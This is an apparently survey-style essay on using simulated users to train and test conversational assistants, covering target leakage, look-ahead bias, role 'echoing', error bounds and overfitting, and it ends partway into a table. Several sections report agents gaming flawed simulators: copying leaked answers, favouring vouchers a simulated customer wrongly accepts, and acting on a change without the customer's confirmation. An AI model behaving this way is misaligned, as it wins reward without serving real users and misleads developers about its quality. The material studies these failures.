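Newer pipelines for customer-service data often use separate prompts for this reason. The instructions in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) forbid writing the dialogue in one pass. Instead, one model reveals the customer's information gradually and another asks for whatever is missing, with simulated software tools answering in between. The assistant can then find the right kettle only by asking or searching.

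### Recommendations aimed at a hidden title

Conversational recommender systems, which suggest films or products through dialogue, have a version of this problem called *target leakage*. A developer picks a film that the simulated user will eventually accept and puts its title in the prompt. If the model playing the recommender can see the title, it only has to steer the conversation to that film. Ramos, Xia and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Interplay* that a simulated user waiting for one particular film will reject others that a real person with the same tastes would happily watch.

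The researchers trained two separate models to replace the single author. Their simulated user receives a summary of a person's tastes, three films the person has reviewed, and the qualities wanted this time, such as a mind-bending thriller with a complex plot. Neither model receives the title. Both learned from the same 52,900 conversations in PEARL, a film-recommendation dataset generated with GPT-3.5, but each learned to write only its own side. The training loss counts a token only when it belongs to the right speaker:

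*L* = −Σₜ *Mₜ* · log *P*(*yₜ* | *y*₍<ₜ₎, *x*)

*Mₜ* is 1 for tokens in the model's own turns and 0 for the rest, so each model takes the whole conversation as input but learns to generate only its own turns.

Ramos and colleagues also measured how often a recommender that wasn't given the title would choose the same film as the original recommender. At the point where the PEARL recommender named the target, their best model named it 2.2% of the time. Qwen3 32B, a much larger model without this training, named it 0.14% of the time. These figures understate the quality of the suggestions, since many films can suit the same request and the trained model's choices were usually similar to the target. But they show that little of the original recommender's accuracy could have come from the conversation itself.

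Ten people compared 50 pairs of conversations, with one conversation in each pair from the separated models and the other from PEARL. They rated the overall quality as similar, but found that the new conversations gave the user significantly more control and sounded less natural. No one used the recommender to find a film, so the study doesn't show that separating the roles leads to better advice. PEARL's recommender also had access to the titles. Masking the user's words doesn't remove that information from the recommender's lines, and the new model may have learned some of their unjustified confidence.

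Information can still leak through the conversation when separate models play the two sides. According to *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026), current prompted simulators often repeat titles from the user's history word for word instead of reasoning from the user's preferences. A recommender given these titles doesn't need to find out what the user likes.

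### Labels written after the conversation

Information from later in a conversation can also leak into the simulator's earlier messages. To make a simulator behave like a particular kind of user, developers often have a language model read a finished conversation and write a label for it, such as "the customer became frustrated". They then train the simulator to produce the user's messages given that label. But the label depends partly on what the assistant did. A customer may have become frustrated because the assistant sent the wrong form three times. Given the same label, the simulated customer may get angry at an assistant that makes no mistakes.

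Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, call this *look-ahead bias*. They illustrate it with a shop assistant that can recommend one of two items. Shoppers buy the first 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half of the recorded conversations ended in a purchase. A simulator trained on the labels "bought" and "left" learns to act out whichever label it is given. Now suppose a new assistant always recommends the better item. Real shoppers would buy in 80% of conversations, but if the labels appear as often as they did in the records, simulated shoppers still buy in 50%. The ratio of the simulated probability of a sale to the true one is

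*P*(bought | request) / *P*(bought | request, better item) = 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625

In longer conversations, such ratios multiply from turn to turn. An assistant trained with these shoppers would get the same average reward for either item, so training would not teach it which one people prefer.

The researchers looked for this bias in simulators trained on WildChat. One simulator received a summary of how the whole conversation had gone, another received no label, and a third generated a description of the user's mood and intent at each turn, based only on the conversation so far. Each simulator talked to a model trained to imitate WildChat's assistants, and the researchers compared the results with the original human conversations.

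| User | Average turns | Highly detailed requests | Step-by-step refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 4.31 | 11.5% | 48.4% |
| Simulator with a summary of the whole conversation | 7.37 | 24.5% | 28.7% |
| Simulator with no label | 3.55 | 11.3% | 32.3% |
| Simulator with a state updated each turn | 4.78 | 21.1% | 30.2% |

The summary made conversations much longer and more than doubled the share with highly detailed requests, which fits the theory that the simulator was working towards a known ending. Updating the state each turn fixed the length, but the requests remained almost as detailed as with the summary, although Tennenholtz and colleagues say that it resolves both distortions. Even the simulator without a label produced too little refinement, so look-ahead bias can't be the main cause of that problem.

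A second experiment supports the remedy more strongly. The researchers trained simulators on people's conversations with nine shopping assistants of different styles, then tested the simulators with four new assistants. With a very terse assistant, people wrote 11.7 words per turn and showed negative feelings in 11.9% of cases. The usual kind of simulator, with a fixed label, wrote 25.4 words and was negative in 26.8%. A simulator that updated its state each turn and also read the assistant's instructions came close to the human figures, at 11.8 words and 12.2%. The experiments tested simulators for use in evaluation, and no assistant was trained with them.

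Projects commonly take the labels in a user profile from complete conversations. Tennenholtz and colleagues give SimulatorArena, which uses profiles of maths students, as an example. A profile that records a student's usual message length may be harmless, but one that says the student needed four explanations partly describes the old tutor. In a refund conversation, "has little patience" is a safe instruction as long as it describes the customer before the conversation begins, because the customer's anger can then depend on what the assistant does.

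### Copies that make the same guesses

Separate prompts hide the order number from the assistant, but the two sides are still copies of one model, with the same vocabulary, general knowledge and idea of what people usually mean. If one copy plays a customer and writes "can you sort this out?", the other may guess the intended remedy because it would have used the phrase in the same way.

Suppose that 60% of real customers who use a certain phrase want a refund and 40% want a replacement. The model playing the customer might use the phrase almost only for refunds, say 95% of the time. The assistant can guess that the customer wants a refund, or it can ask, which always leads to the right result but reduces the reward by a small amount, *c*, for the extra turn. In simulation, the average reward is 0.95 for guessing and 1 − *c* for asking, so training favours guessing whenever *c* is above 0.05.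 With real customers, guessing would average only 0.60, and asking would be better whenever *c* is below 0.40. If *c* is between 0.05 and 0.40, the assistant could therefore learn to skip a useful question, even though neither side has seen the other's prompt.

The numbers are invented, and the mechanism is an inference from how these models work. The experiments described here don't measure it directly. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest it has a limit, because the agents in their private-information mode did badly when they needed each other's facts, even though they were instances of the same model. A model can't guess an arbitrary order number or the name of a stranger's friend from general knowledge. Shared guesses should matter more for things people leave unsaid because they seem obvious, such as what counts as "broken" or whether "the kitchen thing" means the kettle or the toaster.

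Luo and Laban (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *SPASM*. They generated 45,000 conversations in which a client with an invented personality talked to a responder, using every pairing of GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus. They then measured how much the client's words varied between conversations with the same personality. The paper reports that pairs of the same model were consistently more uniform, but its figures do not support this. A DeepSeek client varied less with GPT-4o-mini (an average distance of 0.08) than with another DeepSeek (0.18), and a Qwen client also varied less with GPT-4o-mini (0.09) than with another Qwen (0.16). The responder seems to have mattered more than whether the models matched. Uniform wording also does not show that one model understands another's hints.

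A direct test would pair the same simulated customer with a copy of itself and with an unrelated assistant that is equally good at the task. If the copy guessed what the customer meant more accurately when messages were vague, but lost this advantage with vague messages from people, the likely cause would be that both copies make the same guesses. Using an unrelated model might not remove the problem completely, since language models learn from much of the same text.

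### Customers who start to sell

A model playing a customer can also stop acting like one. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) studied conversations between a customer's agent and a seller's agent about hotel rooms, cars and industrial supplies. They say an agent is *echoing* when it abandons its assigned role and takes on its partner's language, perspective or aims. In one hotel conversation, the seller offers a room with late checkout for $160. The customer's agent, played by Gemini 2.5 Flash, says that it has saved the offer and asks, "Is there anything else I can assist you with today". In another conversation, a buyer of battery cells writes the supplier a formal sales proposal with a price of $3.20 per cell.

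The experiment covered 66 combinations of customer and seller models and more than 2,500 conversations. A GPT-4o judge looked for role changes, or echoing, and agreed with human reviewers on 91% of a sample of 150. The rate of echoing ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model. Across settings, Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations and GPT-5 in 2% to 10%. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales but only 17% of supply negotiations. The measured rates also depend on the judge. On a common sample, GPT-4o found echoing in 28% of conversations and GPT-4.1 found it in 46%.

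Echoing usually began after several exchanges, at turn 7.6 on average, although GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, which rarely echoed, did so earlier. The customer's agent was more prone to it than the seller's. This fits the idea that assistant training favours the service role, but the wording of the prompts may have contributed. The shortest prompt began "You are a customer agent", which resembles the name of a customer-service job, and told the agent to increase the value of the booking. A longer prompt said that the agent represented only the customer's interests and was not responsible for the hotel's success. This reduced echoing in some models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in more than 60% of conversations.

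About 93% of all runs ended in a completed booking, sale or contract. The researchers looked for echoing only in these runs, so every case they counted was a success by the usual measure. A developer who selected training conversations by task completion would have kept every one of those cases. If a simulated refund customer announces that the money is on its way and asks whether it can help with anything else, the transcript may still pass a database check, but an assistant trained on it would be learning to respond to another assistant instead of a customer.

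Shekkizhar and colleagues didn't train any of the models, the two sides were often different models, and no people took part in the conversations. The experiment therefore shows how assistant models behave in a customer's role, which is the role a developer gives a copy of the assistant in self-play. Models may also leave that role more often when bargaining than when reporting a cracked kettle. In medical consultations, most models never echoed, though Llama 3.1 8B did in 30% of conversations. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5's low rate suggests newer models may echo less often.

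### Why the roles slip

Luo and Laban propose three explanations. First, chat models learn from transcripts that label one speaker as the user and the other as the assistant. If two models share a transcript with fixed labels, the model playing the customer may receive the shop's words under the label that normally marks its own, and then continue in the shop's voice. Second, assistant habits persist in the user's role, here as advice and reassurance. Third, once the customer has offered one piece of advice, it stays in the conversation, and both models may treat it as an example to follow.

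The researchers tested a remedy for the labelling problem. In the new format, each model received the same words in the same order, but with its own lines marked as its own and the other side's as the partner's. They kept the models, personalities and other settings the same. With the old format, two human annotators found echoing in 82% of conversations when GPT-4o-mini played both sides. In one, a client who had asked for help with financial planning soon asked the adviser, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" With the new format, the annotators found no echoing in any of the nine pairings. An automatic judge still flagged between 3% and 24% of these conversations, but the annotators rejected all of those verdicts.

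This is good evidence that the format caused most of the echoing in that setup. It doesn't fully separate the first explanation from the other two, because Luo and Laban expect clear labels to weaken those effects as well. Labels also can't easily explain the hotel and car negotiations, where many agents changed roles even though each already kept its own version of the conversation.

The other two explanations remain untested. To test the effect of assistant training, researchers could compare a base model with its assistant version in the customer's role, using the same format for both. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' results, the small Llama models echoed less than many larger ones, which hints that the kind of training matters more than size. To test feedback, researchers could insert a single out-of-role line into some conversations but not others and compare what follows. Echoing tends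 to appear late, which is consistent with feedback but also with a model gradually losing track of its instructions.

The problem may be worse when a model talks to a copy of itself. With the old format, a GPT-4o-mini client echoed in 82% of conversations with a copy of itself, 63% with DeepSeek and 57% with Qwen. A DeepSeek client also echoed most often with a copy of itself, at 41%. But a Qwen client echoed more often with DeepSeek (33%) than with another Qwen (19%). Each figure is based on 50 conversations, so the pattern is only suggestive.

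A simpler precaution is to have each agent state its role before every message, in a field its partner doesn't see. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' tests with GPT and Claude models, this reduced echoing to about 9%. Before training on a conversation, a developer can also search the simulated customer's lines for offers of help and confirmations of refunds, which a check on the database alone will miss.

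## How errors in the user's turns reach the trained assistant

The simulated customer's errors affect which situations the assistant practises in and which of its answers earn a reward, and these effects can add up from turn to turn. The assistant does not learn to talk like the customer, because it is not trained to produce the customer's words.

### How errors add up over a conversation

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, derived an upper limit on how misleading a simulated score can be. They compare one assistant, π, in two settings. *J*_real(π) is the total reward it collects in an average conversation with real users, and *J*_sim(π) is the total with simulated ones. A conversation has *H* turns, and no turn can earn or lose more than *R*_max. The simulator's error at turn *i*, written *δᵢ*, measures how differently real and simulated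 users reply to the same conversation. For every possible reply, take the difference between its probability from a real user and its probability from the simulator, ignore the sign, and add up the differences. The result lies between 0 and 2. Summing over the turns from *i* = 0 to *H* − 1, the limit is

|*J*_real(π) − *J*_sim(π)| ≤ *R*_max · Σᵢ (*H* − *i*) · *δᵢ*

The refund conversation shows where this comes from. Suppose that 90% of real customers and 95% of simulated ones supply the order number when asked, and the rest say they can't find it. The probability of each reply differs by 0.05, so *δ* is 0.1. Real and simulated conversations were alike until this reply, after which five in every 100 simulated ones have taken a different path. The assistant's replies do not add to this difference, because it responds in the same way to the same conversation in both settings. But each later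 customer reply adds a new error, so the difference at any point is at most the sum of the errors so far. An error in the first reply can affect the reward at all *H* turns, while an error in the last can affect only one, so each error has the weight *H* − *i*. Multiplying by *R*_max converts the difference in probabilities into a difference in reward.

With *R*_max = 1 and an error of 0.1 at every turn, a conversation of five turns gives

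0.1 × (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 1.5

out of a possible 5. Ten turns give 5.5 out of a possible 10, so doubling the length multiplies the limit by almost four. At 19 turns the limit reaches 19, which is all the reward there is, and it no longer rules anything out.

This growth with the square of the length depends on a reward at every turn. If a database check scores a refund only once, at the end, each error can reduce only that one score. By the same argument, the limit is then *R*_max times the sum of the errors, which is 0.5 out of 1 after five turns and 1 out of 1 after ten. This limit grows more slowly, but it is a larger share of the possible reward.

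Training on recorded conversations avoids the simulator's errors but has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues derive a limit of the same form, in which the difference between the new assistant's replies and the recorded assistant's replaces the simulator's error. For example, if a tutoring model is trained only on an expert tutor's conversations, its training data contains no students confused by the model's own mistakes.

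### What the limit leaves open

The formula gives only a worst case. It adapts a general result, the simulation lemma, to conversation. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also presents the lemma's bound as growing with the square of a task's effective length, or horizon. According to *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024), the original bound is "quite loose" and becomes meaningless for the long horizons that researchers often use.

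The formula is also loose for conversations because *δ* counts every difference in wording. A simulator that adds "please" to every message could have an error close to 2 without changing the outcome of any refund. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, give the example of a room with a television showing static. A simulator can leave out the static, and so copy the room poorly, yet still be perfect for working out what to do there. Wang and colleagues do not measure *δ* for their simulators, and for free text it would probably be too large to be useful. The formula is more useful for explaining why early errors and long conversations are dangerous.

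It also applies to one fixed assistant, whereas training changes the assistant and favours whatever scores well in simulation. Imagine a simulated customer that behaves realistically except that it happily accepts a voucher in place of a refund. If the assistant rarely offers vouchers, this flaw hardly affects the average error. But if the reward depends on a contented customer, training makes the offer more common until it turns up in most conversations, and the average error is then large. Dann and colleagues make the general point that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still fail at one crucial step that the trained model learns to revisit. They propose choosing the simulator *M̂* whose worst error over all possible policies is smallest:

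min over *M̂* of max over π of |*V*_π(*M*) − *V*_π(*M̂*)|

Here *M* is the real environment and *V*_π is the value of policy π in it. The experiments involve simple control problems, not conversation. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports a customer service agent whose scores stayed high with the simulated customer used in training, but rose and then fell when GPT-4.1 played the customer.

A simulator trained on human conversations has this weakness too. Suh and colleagues note that theirs learned from people's chats with older assistants, so it may become unrealistic as the new assistant takes conversations in directions those chats didn't cover. Starting from a point in a real conversation and simulating only a few turns leaves less time for errors to accumulate. But an assistant trained only on the next turn or two may not learn to ask questions that help later in the conversation.

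Finally, the formula compares two scores for the same assistant, so it doesn't imply that a more accurate simulator trains a better assistant. An accurate simulator gives an accurate score, but the assistant must also be able to learn from the conversations. Bao and colleagues removed sentences from simulated customers' replies and found that training with the same kind of customer used in the test may not help. Across 24 comparisons on the retail tasks, covering several stages of training and three test conditions, training with incomplete replies gave the lower score in 22, by 7.2 points on average. Mixing complete and incomplete replies, or removing more sentences as training went on, did not reliably help.

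### A test with a model in place of the real user

Wang and colleagues tested their argument with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma assistant and a separate, frozen 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the user. In up to seven exchanges, the assistant either tutored a student through a hard maths problem or helped a user revise a document. It received a reward only at the end of the conversation. For maths, the reward was 1 if a judge model found the final answer correct and 0 otherwise. For editing, it was the BLEU score, which measures how many short sequences of words the result shares with a target text.

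One version of the simulator used only a prompt. The researchers fine-tuned the other on user messages written by Qwen3-235B, a much larger model that also played the user in the tests. The table gives averages over three test runs with 200 cases per task.

| Training | Maths: correct answers | Editing: BLEU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 32.2 |
| Recorded conversations, no simulator | 85.0% | 33.8 |
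| Prompted simulator | 89.3% | 26.1 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 91.5% | 34.6 |

Training with the prompted simulator made the assistant better at maths but worse at editing than it had been before any training. It also wrote more, using about 4,000 tokens per editing conversation instead of 2,470. The 2.2-point difference in maths between assistants trained with the two simulators is small compared with the variation between runs, but the difference in editing is far larger than that variation.

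The paper's explanation is that prompted simulators accept wrong answers or leak the solution, though it doesn't report how often either happened. Leaking could explain the fall in editing, because the simulator's prompt contained the target text. If the simulated user quotes from that text, the assistant can score highly by copying the quotation, but learning to do this helps little with a user who doesn't quote.

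When the simulated user accepts wrong answers, the effect on the assistant is less direct. Wang and colleagues describe assistants that win undeserved approval from the simulator, but in this experiment approval did not add to the reward, which came from comparing the result with the reference. A simulated user that accepts a bad edit could still do harm by ending the conversation before the assistant has practised correcting its mistake.

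No people took part at any stage, although the paper presents the fine-tuned simulator as aligned with human behaviour. The experiment shows that an assistant does better with a given test user after practising with an imitation of that user. This agrees with the theory if Qwen3-235B is treated as the real user, but it doesn't show whether the imitation behaved any more like people.

### Training with four simulated users, testing with people

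Suh and colleagues ran a similar comparison, but ended it with a test involving people. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen assistant with different simulated users, keeping the judges, scoring rules and algorithm the same. Every simulator in the main comparison was a frozen 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, separate from the assistant.

The basic prompted simulator received the user's goal, with instructions to be vague at first and make occasional mistakes. A second version continued each conversation from an opening message written by a real person. A third version did the same but also gave the simulator a randomly chosen manner, such as impatience or careless typing. To make the human-trained simulator, the researchers fine-tuned the same Qwen model on the users' side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations. This simulator also started from real opening messages. Each assistant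 trained on roughly 100,000 simulated conversations.

In the human test, 283 participants wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with the help of two anonymous assistants shown side by side. For at least five turns, they chose the better reply and continued from it. With ties counted as half a win, they preferred the assistant trained with the basic prompted simulator to the untrained one 50.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the human-trained simulator 58.1% of the time over the untrained one (54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% of the time over the one trained with the prompted simulator (53.4% to 61.1%).

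The advantage is modest but clear. Participants often described the preferred assistant as personal and attentive to context, though some found its replies too long or too literary when they wanted something brief. They liked the complete drafts from the assistant trained with the prompted simulator, but often found that it wrote stiffly and used too many bullet points.

The human test did not include the prompted simulators with real opening messages, so it can't show how much of the advantage came from those messages rather than the later turns. WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 real conversations held out from WildChat, helps separate these effects. The assistant writes the last reply in each conversation, and judge models check it against a list of about 11 requirements. Suh and colleagues used three judge models that were not used in training.

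| Training | Requirements met | Wins against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – |
| Basic prompted simulator | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Prompted, with real opening messages | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Prompted, with real openings and varied manners | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Human-trained simulator, with real openings | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Recorded conversations, no simulator | 61.0% | 67.9% |

Real opening messages account for 3.0 points of the 7.9-point gap between the basic prompted simulator and the human-trained one. Most of the gap therefore comes from how the simulated user responds to the assistant after the opening.

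The last row weakens the case for simulating users. The researchers trained that assistant without a simulator, rewarding single replies to recorded conversations. It matched the assistant trained with the human-trained simulator and beat all those trained with prompted ones. WildBench favours this method because it also asks for a single reply to a recorded conversation, and the assistant trained with the human-trained simulator did slightly better in complete simulated conversations. But the participants never tried the assistant trained on recorded conversations, so the study doesn't show that people would notice a benefit from simulating users instead.

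### Where a better simulated user helps

The choice of simulator mattered most on open-ended tasks. Compared with the basic prompted simulator, the human-trained one raised the share of requirements met by 12.9 points in creative writing, 11.8 in role play and 10.2 in editing. The difference in maths and coding was not statistically significant. Suh and colleagues suggest that success on those tasks depends mainly on solving the problem, while a good story depends on what the user wants and how that becomes clear during the conversation. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which a poor simulated user ruined editing but not maths. Neither result shows that users matter little in technical work in general. WildBench tests one reply at a time, so it can't measure the benefit of asking a programmer the right question three turns earlier.

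A larger model did not make the prompted simulator much more useful. When the simulator used varied manners and real openings, the assistant trained with the original 14-billion-parameter model scored 57.7% on WildBench, compared with 57.5% for a newer model of the same size and 59.2% for a newer 32-billion-parameter model. Suh and colleagues report no significant gain over the original, although the assistant trained with the 32-billion-parameter model won 53.3% of comparisons against the one trained with the newer 14-billion-parameter model. Larger human-trained simulators did produce better assistants, with scores of 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% for versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

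A likely explanation is that a stronger assistant model writes more fluent messages but not necessarily more human ones, while a larger model trained on people's messages predicts them more accurately. Bao and colleagues also found no consistent advantage for a larger prompted simulator. In an exploratory test, they trained one agent with a 20-billion-parameter model playing the customer and another with a 120-billion-parameter model. After four passes through the training tasks, each agent did better with its own customer, but after eight the reverse was true.

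Some kinds of realism appear to matter more than others. Suh and colleagues found that the trained assistant tended to be better when its simulator resembled real users in message length, in meaning and in when it ended the conversation, but resemblance in word length and capitalisation showed no such pattern. The prompted simulators almost never ended a conversation, so an assistant trained with them would rarely have met a user who chose to leave. The study compared few simulators, so these patterns are only suggestive, but they support the view that a single count of all differences, like *δ*, mixes harmful errors with harmless ones.

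### Testing with other simulated users

A developer usually sees how an assistant performs with the simulator it trained with. Suh and colleagues show how misleading this can be by pairing each assistant with every simulator, including a held-out one that learned from later WildChat conversations and took no part in training the assistants. The judges from training scored the conversations, and the scores are given here on a scale from 0 to 100.

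| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with basic prompted simulator | Trained with prompted simulator, real openings and varied manners | Trained with human-trained simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompted | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Human-trained | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Held-out, human-trained | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The three trained assistants look equally good when tested with the basic prompted simulator, but with the held-out simulator the best scores almost ten points higher than the worst. A developer who tested only with the prompted simulator would have had no reason to choose the assistant that people later preferred.

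Yet even the held-out simulator overstated the benefit of training. In tests with it, the assistant trained with the basic prompted simulator scored 11.9 points higher than the untrained one, but people saw no improvement. Part of this increase may come from the judges, since the assistant had learned during training what these same two models reward. Testing with the held-out simulator identified the better assistant, but it did not show whether training had produced anything that people would value.

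The gap also widened over the course of a conversation. Suh and colleagues compared the assistant trained with the human-trained simulator with one trained with a prompted simulator and real openings. When the human-trained simulator played the user, both assistants scored lower in longer conversations, and the score of the one trained with the prompted simulator fell faster. When the prompted simulator played the user, the difference between the assistants stayed about the same regardless of conversation length. In the human study, the preferred assistant's lead also tended to grow in later turns, though there were too few choices per turn to be sure. One would expect this pattern if errors accumulate, but it doesn't test the formula, which concerns one assistant with two kinds of user.

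### How far the results extend

The assistants in this study had 1.5 or 3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models. A larger assistant may already handle terse or confusing users well, or it may find a simulator's weaknesses faster. All rewards came from judge models, so the study doesn't show what happens when a database check decides whether a refund succeeded. WildChat supplied the goals, the opening messages, the human-trained simulators and the WildBench tasks, so some of the gain on the benchmark may reflect practice with WildChat's particular users. The participants in the human study came from elsewhere, so their preferences are stronger evidence, but they wrote only in English and on just three kinds of writing task.

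*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* later found a much smaller difference between assistants trained with prompted and human-trained simulators. One of its tests paired a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen assistant with separate, frozen 4-billion-parameter Gemma simulators, which started from real opening messages. The untrained assistant met 28.8% of the requirements on WildBench. When an outside judge gave the reward, training raised this to 39.8% with the prompted simulator and 40.6% with the human-trained one, a gap of 0.8 points. The gap was 5.1 points in the closest comparison by Suh and colleagues, which used an assistant of the same size. The later experiment used smaller simulators, a different judge and a reward at every turn, and any of these could explain the smaller gap. It did not test the assistants with people.

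Some of the advantage may also be due to chance in training. Suh and colleagues trained each combination of simulator and assistant once, so their confidence intervals cover variation among test conversations and participants but not among training runs. Bao and colleagues, working on different tasks, trained one agent three times with identical settings, and its success rate varied by 6.1 points. Suh's four simulators ranked in the same order for both sizes of assistant, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but the size of the advantage remains uncertain.

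## Overfitting to a simulated user that never changes

A frozen simulator has the same tendencies throughout training. An assistant trained on thousands of conversations with it can learn those tendencies along with the task, and the reward doesn't distinguish between the two. This is a form of *overfitting*, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training material that don't hold elsewhere.

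The retail agents trained by Bao and colleagues picked up one such habit from training with a frozen gpt-oss-120b as the customer. The researchers tested what the larger agent did when the customer's "yes" to a proposed change was hidden from it. Before training, the agent asked again in 74% of cases and went ahead in 18%. After training with a customer whose replies always arrived complete, it went ahead in 78%. The reward depended only on the final state of the database, and a cooperative simulated customer presumably says yes nearly every time, so the agent gained nothing by waiting for the answer, though a real customer might have refused or corrected the change.

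### How much an assistant loses with new users

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *IB-RL*, a paper from ByteDance on sales and negotiation agents, give an exact expression for the difference between an assistant's score in training and its score with other users. Let *R* be the reward for a conversation. Let *w* be how many times likelier that conversation is with deployed users than with the training simulator, when the same assistant talks to both. The assistant's own messages are equally likely in both settings, so only the user's messages count:

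*w* = ∏ₜ *P*_deployed(*uₜ* | conversation so far) / *P*_training(*uₜ* | conversation so far)

If there are many kinds of deployed user, *w* is the average over them. The expected reward after deployment is then

*J*_deployed = *J*_training − Cov(*R*, 1 − *w*)

where the covariance is taken over training conversations. The proof is short. Multiplying each training reward by *w* gives the conversation the weight it would have among deployed users, so *J*_deployed is the average of *R* · *w*. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the average of *w* is 1. That leaves *J*_training + Cov(*R*, *w*), which is the same expression with the sign moved.

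Suppose an assistant has learned a sales pitch that the simulated customer accepts 80% of the time and real customers accept 30% of the time. The reward is 1 for a sale and 0 otherwise. A conversation that ends in a sale has a weight of 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375, and one that ends in a refusal has a weight of 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5. Since the average of 1 − *w* is zero, the covariance is just the average of *R* · (1 − *w*), and refusals contribute nothing to it:

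Cov(*R*, 1 − *w*) = 0.8 × 1 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.5

The expected reward therefore falls from 0.8 to 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

Unlike the bound on compounding errors, the covariance includes only differences that correlate with the reward. The covariance is negative when the simulated customer is harder to please than real customers.

The formula requires the simulator to have some chance of producing anything that real users say. The paper reverses this condition, requiring that deployed users be able to say whatever the simulator can. Suppose one real caller in ten hangs up immediately and the simulated caller never does. Reweighting the simulated calls can't recover the missing ones, and the average of *w* is 0.9 instead of 1. A language model gives almost any sentence at least a tiny probability, so the condition usually holds in theory, but the weights can then be enormous. They also multiply across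 messages, so ten messages that are each twice as likely to come from real users as from the simulator give a conversation a weight of 1,024. The formula is therefore better for understanding the problem than for measuring it from transcripts.

A gap between the two scores also doesn't prove that training caused it. The formula holds for any assistant, trained or not, and any assistant would do worse with more reluctant users. In the paper's bargaining game, an agent trained against a frozen copy of its own starting model reached a deal in 89.7% of games with that copy and 59.6% of games with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But DeepSeek reached a deal in only 75.3% of games even when it played itself. Detecting overfitting requires testing assistants trained with different simulators on the same new user.

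### Evidence from earlier dialogue systems

Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues at Cambridge made this comparison in 2005, in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*. They trained flight-booking systems that had to obtain and confirm an origin, destination, date and time. The system and the simulated user exchanged abstract moves such as "provide destination, London" rather than sentences.

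The researchers built three user models from 697 recorded calls between people and hand-written booking systems. The simplest, the bigram model, chose the user's reply based only on the system's last move. The Levin model allowed only conventional pairs of question and answer, and the Pietquin model also gave the user a goal and a memory. The researchers froze each model and used it to train one booking strategy over 100,000 simulated calls. A strategy then earned 25 points for each fact obtained and 25 for each fact confirmed, and lost a point for every move.

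The strategy trained with the bigram model scored 129.9 when tested with the same model, above the best hand-written system's 108.2. With the Pietquin model as the user, it scored 62.9. The strategies trained with the other two models did well with the Pietquin model, so that model's difficulty alone does not explain the drop. They also did about as well with the bigram model as the strategy trained with it.

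The cause was that the bigram model replied to remarks that didn't ask anything. A booking system can confirm a fact by mentioning it in passing, as in "flying to London", and the bigram model replied to such remarks because callers in the recordings sometimes had. In many situations, the strategy trained with it learned to confirm facts only this way. The Pietquin model, like most people, usually didn't reply to these remarks when the fact was correct, so the strategy spent turn after turn without getting a confirmation.

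Testing with other user models did not expose every fault, because a held-out simulator can reveal a fault only if it doesn't share the flaw that produced it. All three strategies opened the call by asking for all four facts at once. On average they asked for more than 90% of the missing facts at each step, while the hand-written systems asked for between 24% and 43%. Real callers would probably have been confused or have hung up, but none of the user models had trouble with four questions at once.

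No real callers tested these strategies. As a partial substitute, Schatzmann and colleagues checked whether recorded calls went better when the hand-written system happened to act as a trained strategy would have. The correlation was 0.28 for the Pietquin strategy and 0.16 for the bigram strategy, and the second figure was not statistically significant. Both correlations are weak, but the ranking matches the one from the tests in simulation.

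*Towards End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Dialogue Agents for Information Access* (Dhingra, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested agents both in simulation and with people. The agents helped users who only partly remembered a film's details to find it, and trained with a simulated user that followed written rules and never changed. One agent learned what to ask but relied on hand-written code to interpret the answers. It succeeded in 80% of simulated conversations and 74% of conversations with people. Another agent also learned to interpret the answers. It had the highest success rate in simulation, 83%, but with people it did worse than the first agent.

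The paper attributes the failure to the simulator's small vocabulary of 3,078 distinct words and pairs of words. The more flexible agent had learned its English from that simulator and couldn't handle any English outside it. The same flexibility helped when the researchers made the simulator's answers increasingly irrelevant, and this agent's performance fell the least. The test with people covered 433 conversations with volunteers from the researchers' own institutions. A current language model knows English before it is trained with a simulator, so this particular failure is unlikely now, but an agent with more parts to train still has more ways to adapt to its simulator.

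The survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) described the gap between simulators and humans as the major limitation of this kind of training. Shi, Qian and colleagues published the fullest early study of that gap, *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019). They built six simulated customers for a restaurant-booking system. Three used hand-written rules to decide what to do next, and three used a model trained on human conversations. Each took its wording from templates, sentences that people had written, or a text generator.

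The researchers trained one booking system with each simulator, then tested every system with every simulator in 200 conversations per pair. They also had 100 crowd workers try each system and report whether it had solved their problem, and they counted "partially" as half. The third column of the table averages each system's results with the five simulators that were not used to train it.

| Simulator used in training | Success with that simulator | Average success with the other five | Problems solved, according to people |
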